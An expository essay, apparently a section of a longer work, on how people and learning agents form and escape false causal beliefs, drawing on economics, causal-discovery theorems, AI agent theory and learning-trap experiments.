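Every causal model that people use leaves something out, but these omissions don't always lead to bad decisions. Spiegler gives an exact condition for when they don't. Suppose the agent chooses one variable, A, before observing anything, and cares only about a set of outcomes, M. Her causal graph correctly predicts how A affects M, whatever the true probabilities are, if and only if A and M together form an "ancestral clique" in her graph or in one that is Markov equivalent to it. An ancestral clique is a set of variables in which the graph directly links every pair, and which includes every variable that the graph treats as a cause of any member.

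The dieter's graph fails because it has no direct link between the supplement and the disease. If she cared about the symptom instead of the disease, the same graph would serve her well, since it links supplement and symptom directly and gives neither any other cause. She would also be safe with a cruder graph containing only an arrow from supplement to disease. To fit it, she would compare her rate of illness on days with and without the supplement, and find no difference.

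She could even keep her mistaken belief that the symptom causes the disease, as long as she added an arrow from the supplement to the disease. She would then see that on symptom-free days the supplement seems to raise her risk of disease from zero to a half. This apparent harm exactly cancels the apparent benefit of suppressing the symptom, so she would stop taking the supplement. But she would still be wrong about other interventions. For example, she would expect a different drug that removed the symptom to cure her.

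The dieter's correct average also follows from a general theorem. In the published version of *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?*, Spiegler proves that an agent's estimates are right on average for every distribution if and only if her graph is "perfect", meaning that any two direct causes of the same variable are directly linked. A chain is perfect because no variable in it has two direct causes.

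For an example of an imperfect graph, suppose a forest catches fire on every day that is both dry and windy, and on no other days. Half of all days are dry, half are windy, and the two almost always coincide, so there is a fire on about half of all days. A forecaster who treats dryness and wind as unrelated causes will multiply ½ by ½ and expect a fire on only a quarter of days.

In Spiegler's monetary policy example, the private sector believes that inflation has two unrelated causes, output and the central bank's actions. In fact, unexpected inflation raises output. Under some conditions, the bank can exploit this mistake by varying its policy so that the private sector underestimates inflation on average, which raises average output.

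If all the variables jointly follow a normal distribution, even an imperfect graph gives correct averages. Spiegler (2021), in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, adds that many wrong causal models have little effect on decisions in such settings, but that the same mistakes would be more harmful in other settings.

This protection doesn't extend to beliefs about how variables are related. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a result by Kfir Eliaz and co-authors about medical research that uses a marker, such as blood pressure, in place of a long-term outcome, such as longevity. Suppose salt and longevity are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with blood pressure. A researcher who fits the chain Salt→Blood pressure→Longevity will multiply those two correlations to infer the correlation between salt and longevity. The squares of the two correlations can't add up to more than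 1, so their product can reach at most 0.5. With a long enough chain of well-chosen markers, the inferred correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

In Spiegler's framework, the agent's behaviour doesn't affect her beliefs if every variable that she doesn't regard as a direct consequence of her action is in fact independent of the action, given the causes she assigns to that variable. The dieter violates this condition. She thinks that the symptom is the only direct cause of the disease, but on symptom-free days illness is correlated with taking the supplement.

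Ambuehl and colleagues report that Juan Carlos Carbajal and John Nachbar (2025) proved that when the condition fails, the agent's beliefs depend on her behaviour for all but a "measure-zero" set of the distributions consistent with the true graph. If the true probabilities were drawn at random, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. The theorem doesn't imply that this feedback is strong enough to change what she does.

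### Chess, maths and control variables

Feedback can also protect people from their own mistakes. In *Behavioral Causal Inference*, Spiegler (2025) imagines parents who wonder whether playing chess would improve their children's maths. It has no effect, but the children who like chess are exactly the ones who are good at maths. The first parents let their children play only if they like it, so the records show a perfect correlation between chess and maths. The next parents mistake the correlation for a causal effect and make everyone play.

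Suppose that 20% of children like chess, that doing well at maths is worth 1, and that making a child play against her will is a loss of 0.5. If all the others have to play, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 per child. But the chess players now include many children who are bad at maths, so later parents think chess helps less. The process settles when a quarter of the children who dislike chess have to play. Half of the players are then good at maths and none of the non-players are, so chess seems to be worth 0.5, which equals the loss from making a child play. The average loss has fallen to 0.1 per child.

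More careful parents might control for other variables, for example by comparing only children whose parents have similar scientific backgrounds. In Spiegler's model, this can make things much worse. The average loss depends on whether the sets of control variables are nested, meaning that for any two groups of parents, one controls for everything the other does. When 20% of children like chess, the average loss can never exceed 0.16 if the sets are nested, but it can reach 0.8 if they are not.

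The reason is easiest to see when all parents have the same preferences and the action has no effect on the outcome. If the groups' sets of control variables are nested, one group controls for every variable that affects anybody's choices. It compares cases that match on those variables, finds no effect, and stops responding to them. In the resulting data, only variables that the group with the next largest set controls for still affect choices, so that group finds no effect either. The same reasoning applies to each remaining group, down to the most naive, so the equilibrium loss is zero.

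But suppose one group controls only for education and another only for country of origin. Each group's choices vary with something the other ignores, so each creates correlations that the other may mistake for causal effects. In the worst case, the loss is as large as it would be without equilibrium forces. Spiegler suggests that nested controls are plausible when everyone wants the same data but some people have better access to them. Controls are less likely to be nested if people get data from separate social-media echo chambers or from experts in different fields.

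These figures are upper bounds, so they don't tell us how much typical parents lose.

### Which wrong models survive competition

So far, the agent has never considered replacing her model. Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* shows that comparing it with others need not lead her to the true model, even with an infinite amount of data. Whether a wrong model persists depends on how accurately it predicts, in the long run, the outcomes that occur in equilibrium, and on how tightly the agent's prior beliefs concentrate on the versions of the model that support that equilibrium.

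An agent's prior can determine whether she ever abandons a wrong model. Suppose she will switch only to a rival that makes the data at least 20 times as likely as her own model does. Her model has many possible settings, and one of them, to which she gave an initial weight of 10%, correctly predicts what happens when she takes her usual action. As long as she keeps to that action, her model as a whole gives any run of data at least 10% of its true probability. Even the correct model can therefore never make the data more than 10 times as likely as hers does, so she will never switch to it. With an initial weight of only 1% on that setting, the ratio could in principle reach 100, and she might switch after some runs of data.

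This also suggests why, as Ba finds, a simple wrong model with an entrenched prior can be more robust than a complicated correct one. The complicated model's initial weight is spread over many more settings, so each starts with very little.

The praying tribe's model, which fits all the tribe's data, would do well in such a contest, but the dieter's would do badly. At a rate of 0.13 a day, a rival model with the true structure would pass the threshold of 20 in just over three weeks. Her error therefore depends much more than the tribe's does on not looking for alternatives, or on not having all three variables in one dataset.

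In *Which Misperceptions Persist?* (2023), Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani study a population in which each generation learns from data the previous one produced, and models that lead to better actions become more common. An equilibrium can therefore survive the arrival of a model that fits the data better if that model leads its users to actions with lower payoffs.

Suppose every gardener believes the thirsty model and waters heavily. The model predicts that 80% of seedlings will survive, but only 70% do. A newcomer has a model that predicts 70% survival with heavy watering and 75% with light. Her model fits the existing data perfectly, but she waters lightly because of it, and only half of her seedlings survive. Her model dies out, and the thirsty model remains even though it fit the existing data less well.

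Fudenberg and Lanzani also consider newcomers who drop a qualitative assumption, such as the independence of two variables. The dieter assumes that supplement and disease are independent given the symptom. A newcomer who dropped this assumption would stop buying the supplement and save an average of 1/6 a day, so selection by payoffs would also work against the dieter's model.

### A government that learns and forgets

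The best-known economic application of these ideas is Thomas Sargent's account of inflation in *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999). A government sets an inflation target, which the public knows, and actual inflation differs from the target by a random shock. Unemployment averages 5% and falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected, by one point for each point of surprise. The government's model leaves out expectations and assumes that unemployment depends linearly on inflation itself. The government estimates this relationship from past data.

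Suppose the government dislikes both problems and wants to minimise the sum of their squares. If its target is always 5%, all the variation in inflation comes from shocks, and each extra point of inflation goes with one point less unemployment. The government therefore estimates

unemployment = 10 − inflation.

On this line, the sum of squares is smallest when inflation and unemployment are both 5%, so it keeps its target. It believes zero inflation would push unemployment up to 10%. In fact, unemployment would stay at 5% on average, because the public would expect zero inflation.

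Like the dieter's model, this one has the wrong structure, but the data do not contradict it. Expected inflation never changes in equilibrium, so leaving it out does not affect the line's fit. The government is wrong about targets it never tries, so its mistake is also an off-path error.

The government can escape if it gives more weight to recent data than to old data, as it might if it suspects that the economy changes over time. Sooner or later, an unusual run of shocks will make the line look flatter. Suppose the government now estimates that each point of inflation reduces unemployment by only half a point:

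unemployment = 7.5 − 0.5 × inflation.

Its best target on this line is 3%, and it expects unemployment to rise to 6%. But the public expects the lower inflation, so unemployment stays at 5%. The new data make the line look even flatter, which leads to another cut in the target. If the line becomes completely flat, the best target is zero. A small accident has led to something like an experiment, and inflation falls quickly.

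In *Escaping Nash Inflation* (2002), In-Koo Cho, Noah Williams and Sargent found that these escapes recur because low inflation doesn't last. Once the target settles near zero, the variation in inflation again comes only from shocks, and the old data gradually lose their influence. The government rediscovers a line on which each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by one point. Starting from zero inflation, it uses that line to set a target of 2.5%, which the public comes to expect. It then re-estimates the line and raises the target to 3.75%, and inflation drifts back towards 5%.

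If the government instead gave equal weight to all its data, each new observation would matter less and less, and its estimates could settle permanently at the 5% outcome. Discounting the past makes the escape possible, but it also makes the government forget what it learned. The government can't keep the lesson in its model, because no single line can fit both a year in which inflation surprised the public and a year in which the public expected it.

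## What free experiments can reveal, and what they cost

The government in Sargent's model stopped believing in a trade-off between inflation and unemployment only after a run of chance shocks moved its inflation target. It could have discovered its mistake sooner by choosing targets at random and comparing the average unemployment that followed each one. According to the fourth position, an agent that can run this kind of experiment on every relevant variable can work out the entire causal structure, whatever it believed at the start.

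### Coffee, phone and sleep

Suppose the woman who suspects her phone of spoiling her sleep also begins to suspect her evening coffee. Both do spoil it, and coffee also makes her reach for the phone, so the true graph has three arrows: coffee→phone, coffee→sleep and phone→sleep. Three variables can form 25 graphs without cycles. Assume for now that no hidden factor affects two of the variables, and that she has enough data to measure every correlation exactly.

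In her ordinary records, each pair of variables is correlated, even when she holds the third fixed. Every pair must therefore have a direct link, which leaves six graphs, one for each causal order of the three variables.

In the phone experiment, she flips a coin each evening to decide whether she must lock the phone away or use it. She sleeps worse on phone nights, so the phone affects sleep. Coffee and phone use are now unrelated overall but correlated among the bad nights, which is the pattern a collider produces, so coffee must affect sleep too. She still can't tell whether coffee normally affects her phone use, because the coin flip now determines it instead of its usual causes.

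In the coffee experiment, she flips a coin to choose between coffee and decaf. Coffee increases phone use and worsens sleep, and each effect remains when she holds the other variable fixed. Phone use and sleep are also directly linked, but she can't tell in which direction.

In the sleep experiment, an alarm wakes her on random nights. This changes neither her coffee drinking nor her phone use, so sleep causes neither. Coffee drinking and phone use remain correlated, but the experiment doesn't show which causes the other, or whether either or both affect sleep.

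| What she does | What remains open | Graphs left, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps ordinary records | all three directions | 6 |
| Randomises the phone | whether coffee affects the phone | 2 |
| Randomises coffee | direction between phone and sleep | 2 |
| Randomises sleep | direction between coffee and phone; what affects sleep | 8 |

Any two of the three experiments rule out every graph except the true one. The sleep experiment is the least informative because sleep comes last in the causal order, so randomising it removes two of the three arrows. But she couldn't know this without already knowing the graph.

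### How many experiments it takes

Two experiments are enough here because, as Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) prove in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, N − 1 experiments suffice to identify any graph on N > 2 variables if each experiment randomises one variable. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer, even if it chooses each experiment based on earlier results.

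The proof is based on pairs of variables. An experiment that randomises exactly one member of a pair shows whether that member directly affects the other. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether the two are linked, but not necessarily in which direction. An experiment that randomises both reveals nothing about the link between them. In the worst case, each pair needs two tests, either one randomising each variable alone, or one randomising a single variable and one randomising neither.

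Randomising several variables at once makes this much faster. With eight variables, we can number them in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises exactly one member of each pair. The only problem is that all three experiments randomise variable 111, so arrows into it never show up. A fourth round without any intervention solves this.

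In general, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are sufficient and in the worst case necessary. For 1,000 variables that is 10 experiments, compared with 999 if we randomise one variable at a time. Eberhardt and colleagues also treat the case in which an experimenter can randomise at most k variables at once, where k is less than half of N. The number is then

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k).

With 16 variables and a limit of four, this gives seven experiments, against five without the limit and 15 one at a time.

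These are remarkably small numbers, but the theorem needs a long list of assumptions:

- No unmeasured factor is a common cause of two of the variables.
- There are no feedback loops among the variables.
- The variables don't influence which cases end up in the data.
- The same graph applies to every case.
- The data show exactly the independences that the graph implies. This rules out sampling error, and also coincidences such as two effects of coffee that cancel out. The second part of this requirement has the name "faithfulness".
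- The experimenter can randomise any variable, independently of the others, without disturbing anything else in the system.

The first assumption is the least plausible for an agent that starts with a badly wrong model, because such an agent has no particular reason to think it is measuring the right things.

### Hidden common causes

Randomising the woman's coffee cuts its connection with everything that usually makes her drink it, including causes she has never thought of. But Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, shows that experiments only partly take care of hidden causes on their own.

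Eberhardt's main example is a pair of models with three observed variables and two hidden ones, which we can fit to the woman's case. Deadlines at work affect both her coffee drinking and her sleep. Noisy neighbours affect both her phone use and her sleep. Each occurs on half of all days, independently of the other, and she records neither. In the first model, the rest is as follows:

- She drinks coffee on 80% of deadline days and 20% of other days.
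- She uses the phone on 80% of nights if she has had coffee or the neighbours are noisy, and on 20% otherwise.
- She sleeps badly on 80% of nights if there is a deadline, noise or phone use, and on 20% otherwise.

In the first model, coffee affects her sleep only by making her use the phone. In the second model, coffee also has a direct effect. On nights when she uses the phone but drinks no coffee, her risk of sleeping badly is always 80% in the first model. In the second, it is 84%, 64%, 79% or 84%, depending on the combination of deadline and noise.

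The two models give exactly the same probabilities for her ordinary records and for experiments that randomise coffee alone, the phone alone or sleep alone. To tell them apart, she has to control coffee and the phone together. If she always uses the phone, the second model predicts bad sleep on 80% of nights with coffee and 77.75% without it, while the first predicts 80% either way. By the usual sample-size formula, she would need more than 10,000 nights, or about 28 years, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

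In 2005 Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that for N variables, N experiments that each randomise one variable would always be enough, even with hidden common causes. This pair of models is a counterexample. Eberhardt proves that if hidden common causes are possible, N experiments are necessary in the worst case. One of them must randomise all but one of the variables at once, another at least all but two, and so on. For eight variables, allowing hidden common causes raises the requirement from four experiments to eight, including one that randomises seven variables at once.

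A third model in the same paper defeats even these. Coffee again has a direct effect on phone nights, but the size and sign of the effect depend on the hidden causes:

| Hidden conditions on a phone night | Bad sleep without coffee | Bad sleep with coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline and noise | 80% | 82.5% |
| Deadline only | 80% | 77.5% |
| Noise only | 80% | 70% |
| Neither | 80% | 90% |

The four conditions are equally common, so the average is 80% with or without coffee. No experiment on coffee, phone and sleep, however large, can distinguish this model from the one in which coffee has no direct effect. To discover the effect, she would also have to record the deadlines and the noise.

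Eberhardt uses the third model to argue against the interventionist account of causation, associated with the philosopher James Woodward. On that account, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed. Coffee is not a direct cause of bad sleep relative to the three variables she measures, but it becomes one when she measures five. An interventionist can accept this without contradiction, because the definition is relative to a set of variables. But two experimenters could carry out every intervention flawlessly and still disagree about whether coffee affects sleep, because one measured more variables.

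Such cases may be rare. The third model depends on an exact cancellation, and if one of the percentages were slightly different, a large enough experiment would generally reveal the effect. Eberhardt acknowledges that nobody knows how common these models are. He concludes that experiments can't serve as a gold standard on their own, because what they reveal depends on the experimenter's other assumptions.

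The right assumption can replace many experiments. Suppose all effects are linear, so they multiply along a path and add up across paths. If the coffee experiment gives an effect of 0.5 on phone use, and the phone experiment gives an effect of 0.4 on sleep, the route through the phone contributes 0.2. If the coffee experiment also gives a total effect of 0.3 on sleep, the remaining 0.1 must be direct. She never has to randomise coffee and phone use at the same time. Eberhardt reports a 2010 result with Patrik Hoyer and Richard Scheines that one-variable experiments always suffice for linear models, even with hidden common causes and feedback, and without assuming faithfulness. But an agent that is wrong about the causal structure may well be wrong about linearity too.

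### What would have happened otherwise

Even knowing what every intervention would do leaves some causal questions open. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three layers of causal information: what we see, what happens when we act, and what would have happened if we had acted differently.

They illustrate the layers with an imaginary drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. The drug saves all the resistant patients who take it and kills the others. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors can't see resistance, but they prescribe the drug mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients have.

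At the first layer, the drug looks excellent, because the hospital's records show that 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. At the second layer, only 25% of patients would survive if the hospital treated everybody, compared with 40% if it treated nobody. At the third layer, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. The doctors' own policy keeps 44% of patients alive, which is better than treating everyone or no one, so a trial that reported only the average effect would be a poor reason to ban the drug.

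The causal hierarchy theorem states that information from one layer almost never determines the answers to all questions at a higher one. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions for the step from seeing to acting. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes this as a way of saying that correlation never implies causation without further assumptions.

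For the step from acting to imagining, Bareinboim and colleagues give a very small example. A drug trial finds that half of the patients recover with treatment and half without it. Two models fit:

| | Half of the patients | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Inert drug | recover either way | die either way |
| Double-edged drug | recover only if treated | recover only if untreated |

Both models predict a recovery rate of 50% under every intervention. Suppose a patient took the drug and died. If the drug is inert, she would have died anyway, but if it is double-edged, the drug killed her. No trial can show which is true, because nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it from her.

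An agent that cares only about the overall recovery rate loses nothing by believing the wrong model, as long as it can't tell the two kinds of patient apart. But if a blood test could distinguish them, the double-edged drug could be used to save everyone, while the inert one would still be useless. An agent convinced that the drug is inert would see no reason to look for such a test. As in Eberhardt's third model, measuring more variables would allow experiments to detect a difference that was previously undetectable.

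Causal inference is still possible despite the theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem shows the need for assumptions, and much of their work concerns which ones suffice. The theorem also has exceptions. For example, if a fair coin sets X, and Y always equals X, the results of interventions determine every counterfactual. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a version closer to an individual agent's situation, in which two deterministic models agree on everything in a finite history but disagree about interventions. It measures how far one must depart from that history to tell the models apart.

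### What a robust agent must know

Another argument that agents can acquire causal knowledge starts with an agent that already performs well in many different conditions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that such an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment.

In this setting, the agent is told how the environment has changed and chooses a policy without further training. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables, including random mixtures of interventions. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. If its regret is zero under all these changes, the causal graph and all the probabilities for everything that affects its payoff can be worked out from its choices. This holds for almost all decision tasks, with exceptions such as tasks in which some variable never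 affects the expected payoff.

The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an app predicts each evening whether the woman will sleep badly, and scores a point whenever it is right. We tell it that with probability q somebody will make her use her phone, and that otherwise she will take a pill that guarantees a good night. For small q, the app predicts a good night. Suppose it switches to predicting a bad one when q passes 5/6. At that point the two predictions must be equally good, so if p is the chance of a bad night with compulsory phone use,

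(5/6) × p = 1/2,

which gives p = 60%. The app has revealed what it takes P(bad sleep | do(phone)) to be, although it only ever answers "good" or "bad". This is the figure from model A, in which the phone spoils her sleep. If the app had learned model B, in which bad sleep leads to phone use, it would put p at 40% and predict a good night whatever the value of q.

If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the recovered probabilities have a small error proportional to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. These theorems are about the information in the agent's policy, so they don't show that the agent consults anything resembling a graph when it decides.

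The result rules out false causal beliefs only for agents that do well under the full range of shifts. Suppose the woman uses the app only on nights when she has locked her phone away. Model B, which is true, predicts bad sleep on 40% of these nights. So does model D, in which using the phone would raise her risk to 90%. An app that has learned model D will predict a good night every evening, which is the best possible prediction, so its regret is zero. If somebody made her use the phone, the app would predict a bad night and be wrong 60% of the time, but its record contains no evidence of this flaw.

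An agent that creates its own conditions is in the same position as the app. Its habits keep the environment in one state, and its performance there is little evidence of how it would perform in others. It can't observe its own regret, because that depends on the payoffs of actions it doesn't take. The praying tribe gives up one unit of utility every day without any sign of the loss. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, however strong the incentive. The theorem describes what an agent needs to succeed under many interventions, but something other than the agent's usual policy has to supply those interventions.

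Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when an app makes a prediction and nobody acts on it. This assumption excludes most of the agents in the earlier sections, but it doesn't seem essential. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, reports that he and Karthika Mohan extended the result in 2025 to decisions that do affect the environment. In one of his examples, a controller switches on a lawn sprinkler, which changes the lawn's humidity, and the humidity determines the controller's reward. The extension still requires the agent to adapt to shifts.

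Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the variety of environments with a variety of goals. Their agent lives in one environment and can carry out sequences of up to n sub-goals. It succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Someone who knows only how it chooses between goals can then estimate the probability P of any transition from one state to another after a given action. The error is at most

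√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be met, such as making a transition happen at most 50 times in 100 attempts or making it happen more than 50 times. The agent's choice shows which goal it considers more achievable. For a transition with a probability of 50% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points if n = 101 and at most 2.4 points if n = 1,001.

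Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is only good at immediate goals, its choices imply no useful bound on the transition probabilities, even if it performs perfectly. For longer goals, an imperfect agent's estimate of a rare transition's probability may still be far off relative to the true value. That could matter a great deal if the transition is a catastrophe.

The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other, which rules out permanent catastrophes. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues the search for theorems of this type, studying agents that make decisions under uncertainty.

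### The price of trying everything

The counting theorems treat all experiments as equally easy and safe to run. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, point out that randomising a variable is sometimes impossible or unethical. Even when randomising is possible and ethical, an agent can often carry out only a few interventions, and it may not be able to observe the relevant variables directly. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) concludes from simulations that learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors with a tightly limited number of interventions is "practically intractable".

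The worst experiments are those that nobody can undo. To see why these pose a special problem, we need a standard for how much an agent should explore. A natural one is asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent to do as well as possible in the long run. Let hₜ be everything that has happened to the agent up to time t. Let V*(hₜ) be the highest expected discounted reward still attainable after that history, and V^π(hₜ) the expected discounted reward if the agent continues with its policy π. The agent is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if

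V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1

in every environment in the class.

An agent that meets this standard can't settle on a false belief that keeps reducing its reward. AIXI with a dogmatic prior fails the standard, because the belief that deviating leads to hell can keep it on an inferior policy forever. But the standard doesn't limit how much reward an agent loses while it learns. It also compares the agent's performance only with what is still attainable, so an agent that has destroyed all its prospects counts as optimal.

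Suppose the praying tribe might live in a world where the sun rises whatever the tribe does, or in one where the sun never rises again if the tribe misses a single prayer. To be asymptotically optimal in the first world, the tribe must eventually skip a prayer, because praying forever would waste effort on a useless ritual. But the two worlds look exactly the same until it skips one, so a policy that is certain to skip a prayer in the first world is also certain to skip one in the second, where the sun then never rises again. After that, every policy is worth zero, so the tribe still counts as asymptotically optimal.

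The tribe can't avoid this by timing the test carefully. Even if it waits a thousand years or leaves the decision to a lottery, it will run the test in both worlds as long as it is certain to run it at some point.

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter (2021) prove a general version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. For any event the agent could bring about, including its own destruction, one of these environments behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent has to perform well in that environment too, so it has to keep trying to bring the event about for as long as it can.

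They conclude that, with probability 1, the agent will end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", which roughly means that it can no longer cause its own destruction. They assume that the real environment never offers a prospect of nearly maximal reward. Without that assumption, the agent might have nothing better to look for and could stop exploring.

Most theoretical work on learning agents avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, as Richens and colleagues do. Cohen and his co-authors argue that this assumption may have misled researchers about how to explore safely. An agent could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by considering fewer environments. If the tribe were sure that a missed prayer could bring at most one day of darkness, it could test its belief without risking much. But it would have to be right about that limit, and it can't check by experiment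 without risking the worse outcome it has ruled out.

Cohen and his co-authors propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by sometimes handing control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. This is safer, but it guarantees only that Mentee's performance will approach the mentor's, not the best possible. A Mentee whose mentor prays every morning could therefore go on praying forever, because it avoids the experiments its mentor avoids and can keep the same false beliefs about what would happen if it tried them.

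### An agent that expects surprises

A less drastic reason to explore is the suspicion of missing something one can't name. Halpern and colleagues call an agent with this suspicion "introspective". She gives each action a probability ξ of producing a surprise, and puts a value v* on what the surprise would teach her. Their ordinary agent may have to abandon her beliefs several times, but each time she is certain that the truth is among her new candidates.

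After each observation, she updates these probabilities using a rule τ. She is in an introspective steady state if she takes the action she thinks is best and its results change neither her beliefs about the models nor her expectations of surprise.

Such states can contain false beliefs. For example, suppose a tribe prays every day and would skip the ritual only if it put the chance of a surprise at 8% or more. If it puts that chance at 5%, it is open to the idea that it has overlooked something, but it still prays every day.

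A higher ξ would make the tribe skip the prayer, but the framework doesn't ensure that ξ is high for the action that would expose the error. The tribe might expect surprises from praying in a different language but not from skipping the prayer. The framework also allows the rule τ to lower the tribe's suspicions for bad reasons. After thousands of uneventful mornings, the tribe might conclude that surprises are generally unlikely, even though sunrises that follow prayers are no evidence about mornings without prayer.

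Raising v* for every action is also dangerous, because the agent can't describe the surprise and so can't tell whether it will be an instructive failure or an irreversible one. If she mistakes an irreversible failure for an instructive one, she will explore and fall into the same traps as an asymptotically optimal agent.

A surprise also needn't lead to the truth. The tribe would adopt the correct model after a missed prayer only because Halpern and colleagues chose its fallback beliefs that way. They could equally have chosen a model in which the god forgives one missed prayer a year. That model would also explain the unexpected sunrise, and the tribe would resume praying the next morning.

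## How people fall into and escape false causal beliefs

Psychologists have built laboratory tasks in which people face the same choice as the praying tribe. They can avoid an option they believe is harmful, but then they never find out whether it is. Many adults settle on a false belief in these tasks and keep it until the experiment ends. In other experiments, people have the data that would correct their false causal beliefs but learn from them slowly or badly.

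### The hot stove

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the same tendency in people and organisations the hot-stove effect. They showed that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are. A person or firm can therefore look averse to risk and novelty without having that trait.

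A small calculation shows where the bias comes from. Suppose a café serves a good lunch half the time, and a good lunch scores 1 and a bad one 0. A newcomer tries it once and returns for a second lunch only if the first was good. If the first lunch was bad, her estimate of the café stays at 0. If it was good, her average after two lunches is either 1 or 0.5, with equal probability. Across many newcomers, the average estimate is

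½ × 0 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.375,

although the true figure is 0.5. Every lunch is a fair sample, but the newcomers who start with bad luck never collect the data that would correct it.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the result to learners who try an option less often when they think badly of it, rather than avoid it altogether. If the newcomer goes back once after a bad lunch and three times after a good one, the average estimate is still only about 0.44. According to Denrell and March, the bias is weaker in learners who adapt slowly or remember unreliably, but they also stay longer with options that really are poor.

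### Safe bees that people avoid

The hot-stove effect depends on bad luck, but people can also settle on a false belief when every outcome is perfectly predictable. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms despite extensive experience, and describes one that arises from selective attention. Participants play beekeepers who decide which cartoon bees to approach for honey. A bee is dangerous only if it has a certain combination of two features, such as two legs and a dotted body. A participant stung by a two-legged, dotted bee may conclude that all two-legged bees are dangerous and avoid them. She will then never discover that two-legged, striped bees are safe.

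Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, ran this task with 456 adults. Approaching a safe bee earned 1 point, approaching a dangerous one cost 3, and avoiding a bee had no effect on the score. About half of the participants learned what each bee was even if they avoided it. The others learned only about the bees they approached. The experimenters also varied the order of the first 24 bees. A misleading order made a single feature seem sufficient, while a helpful order presented every kind of safe bee before the first dangerous one. After 96 learning trials, participants followed these rules in a final test:

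| Feedback | Order of early bees | Correct two-feature rule | False one-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every bee | random | 72% | 5% |
| On every bee | misleading | 72% | 8% |
| On every bee | helpful | 84% | 4% |
| Only on bees approached | random | 48% | 21% |
| Only on bees approached | misleading | 40% | 43% |
| Only on bees approached | helpful | 54% | 29% |

The remaining participants followed neither rule. When the order was random, giving people feedback only on the bees they approached raised the share in the trap from 5% to 21%. A misleading start raised it to 43%. The helpful order did not lower the share in the trap compared with a random order, though slightly more people found the correct rule.

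Avoiding the doubtful bees was a poor choice. With a random order, each of the four combinations of relevant features appears 24 more times after the first block of 16 trials. Someone who tests a combination once loses 3 points if it is dangerous and gains a total of 24 if it is safe. By the same reasoning as for the tribe, the test is worthwhile if the combination has more than a 3/27 (about 11%) chance of being safe. People in the trap were therefore either very confident that the bees were dangerous or not thinking about the value of information. Those who mostly used a one-feature rule finished with an average of 98 points, compared with 123 for those who mostly used the correct rule.

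People rarely leave this trap unaided. In a 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues, fewer than 5% of those who fell into it in the first few blocks escaped later, despite many more opportunities. This is good evidence of a stable false belief in the strict sense, since the participants' own choices kept them from seeing that they were wrong. The basic finding has also replicated well. In a 2023 replication of Rich and Gureckis's first experiment, the two kinds of feedback differed by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original, and another replication in 2021 also succeeded. But these experiments were short sessions with cartoon bees, so they don't show how long such a belief would last in ordinary life.

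### Why young children do better

If avoidance keeps people believing the false rule, those who take more risks should be more likely to learn the truth. Liquin and Gopnik tested this in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (2022), using a game in which players decide whether to put blocks on a machine. Three of the four types of block win a star or a sticker, and the fourth type loses two. Of 42 adults who played 16 turns, 10% identified the correct rule afterwards, while 69% gave a rule based on one feature.

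In a later study, 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults played under closely matched conditions. Compared with adults, four- and five-year-olds had about ten times the odds of giving the correct rule instead of a one-feature rule, and six- and seven-year-olds had about three times the odds. To find out why, the experimenters asked everyone to guess what each of the first four blocks would do. They found no evidence that children and adults guessed differently. But when four- and five-year-olds expected to lose stickers by trying a block, they tried it anyway about 76% of the time, compared with 28% for the older children and 6% for adults.

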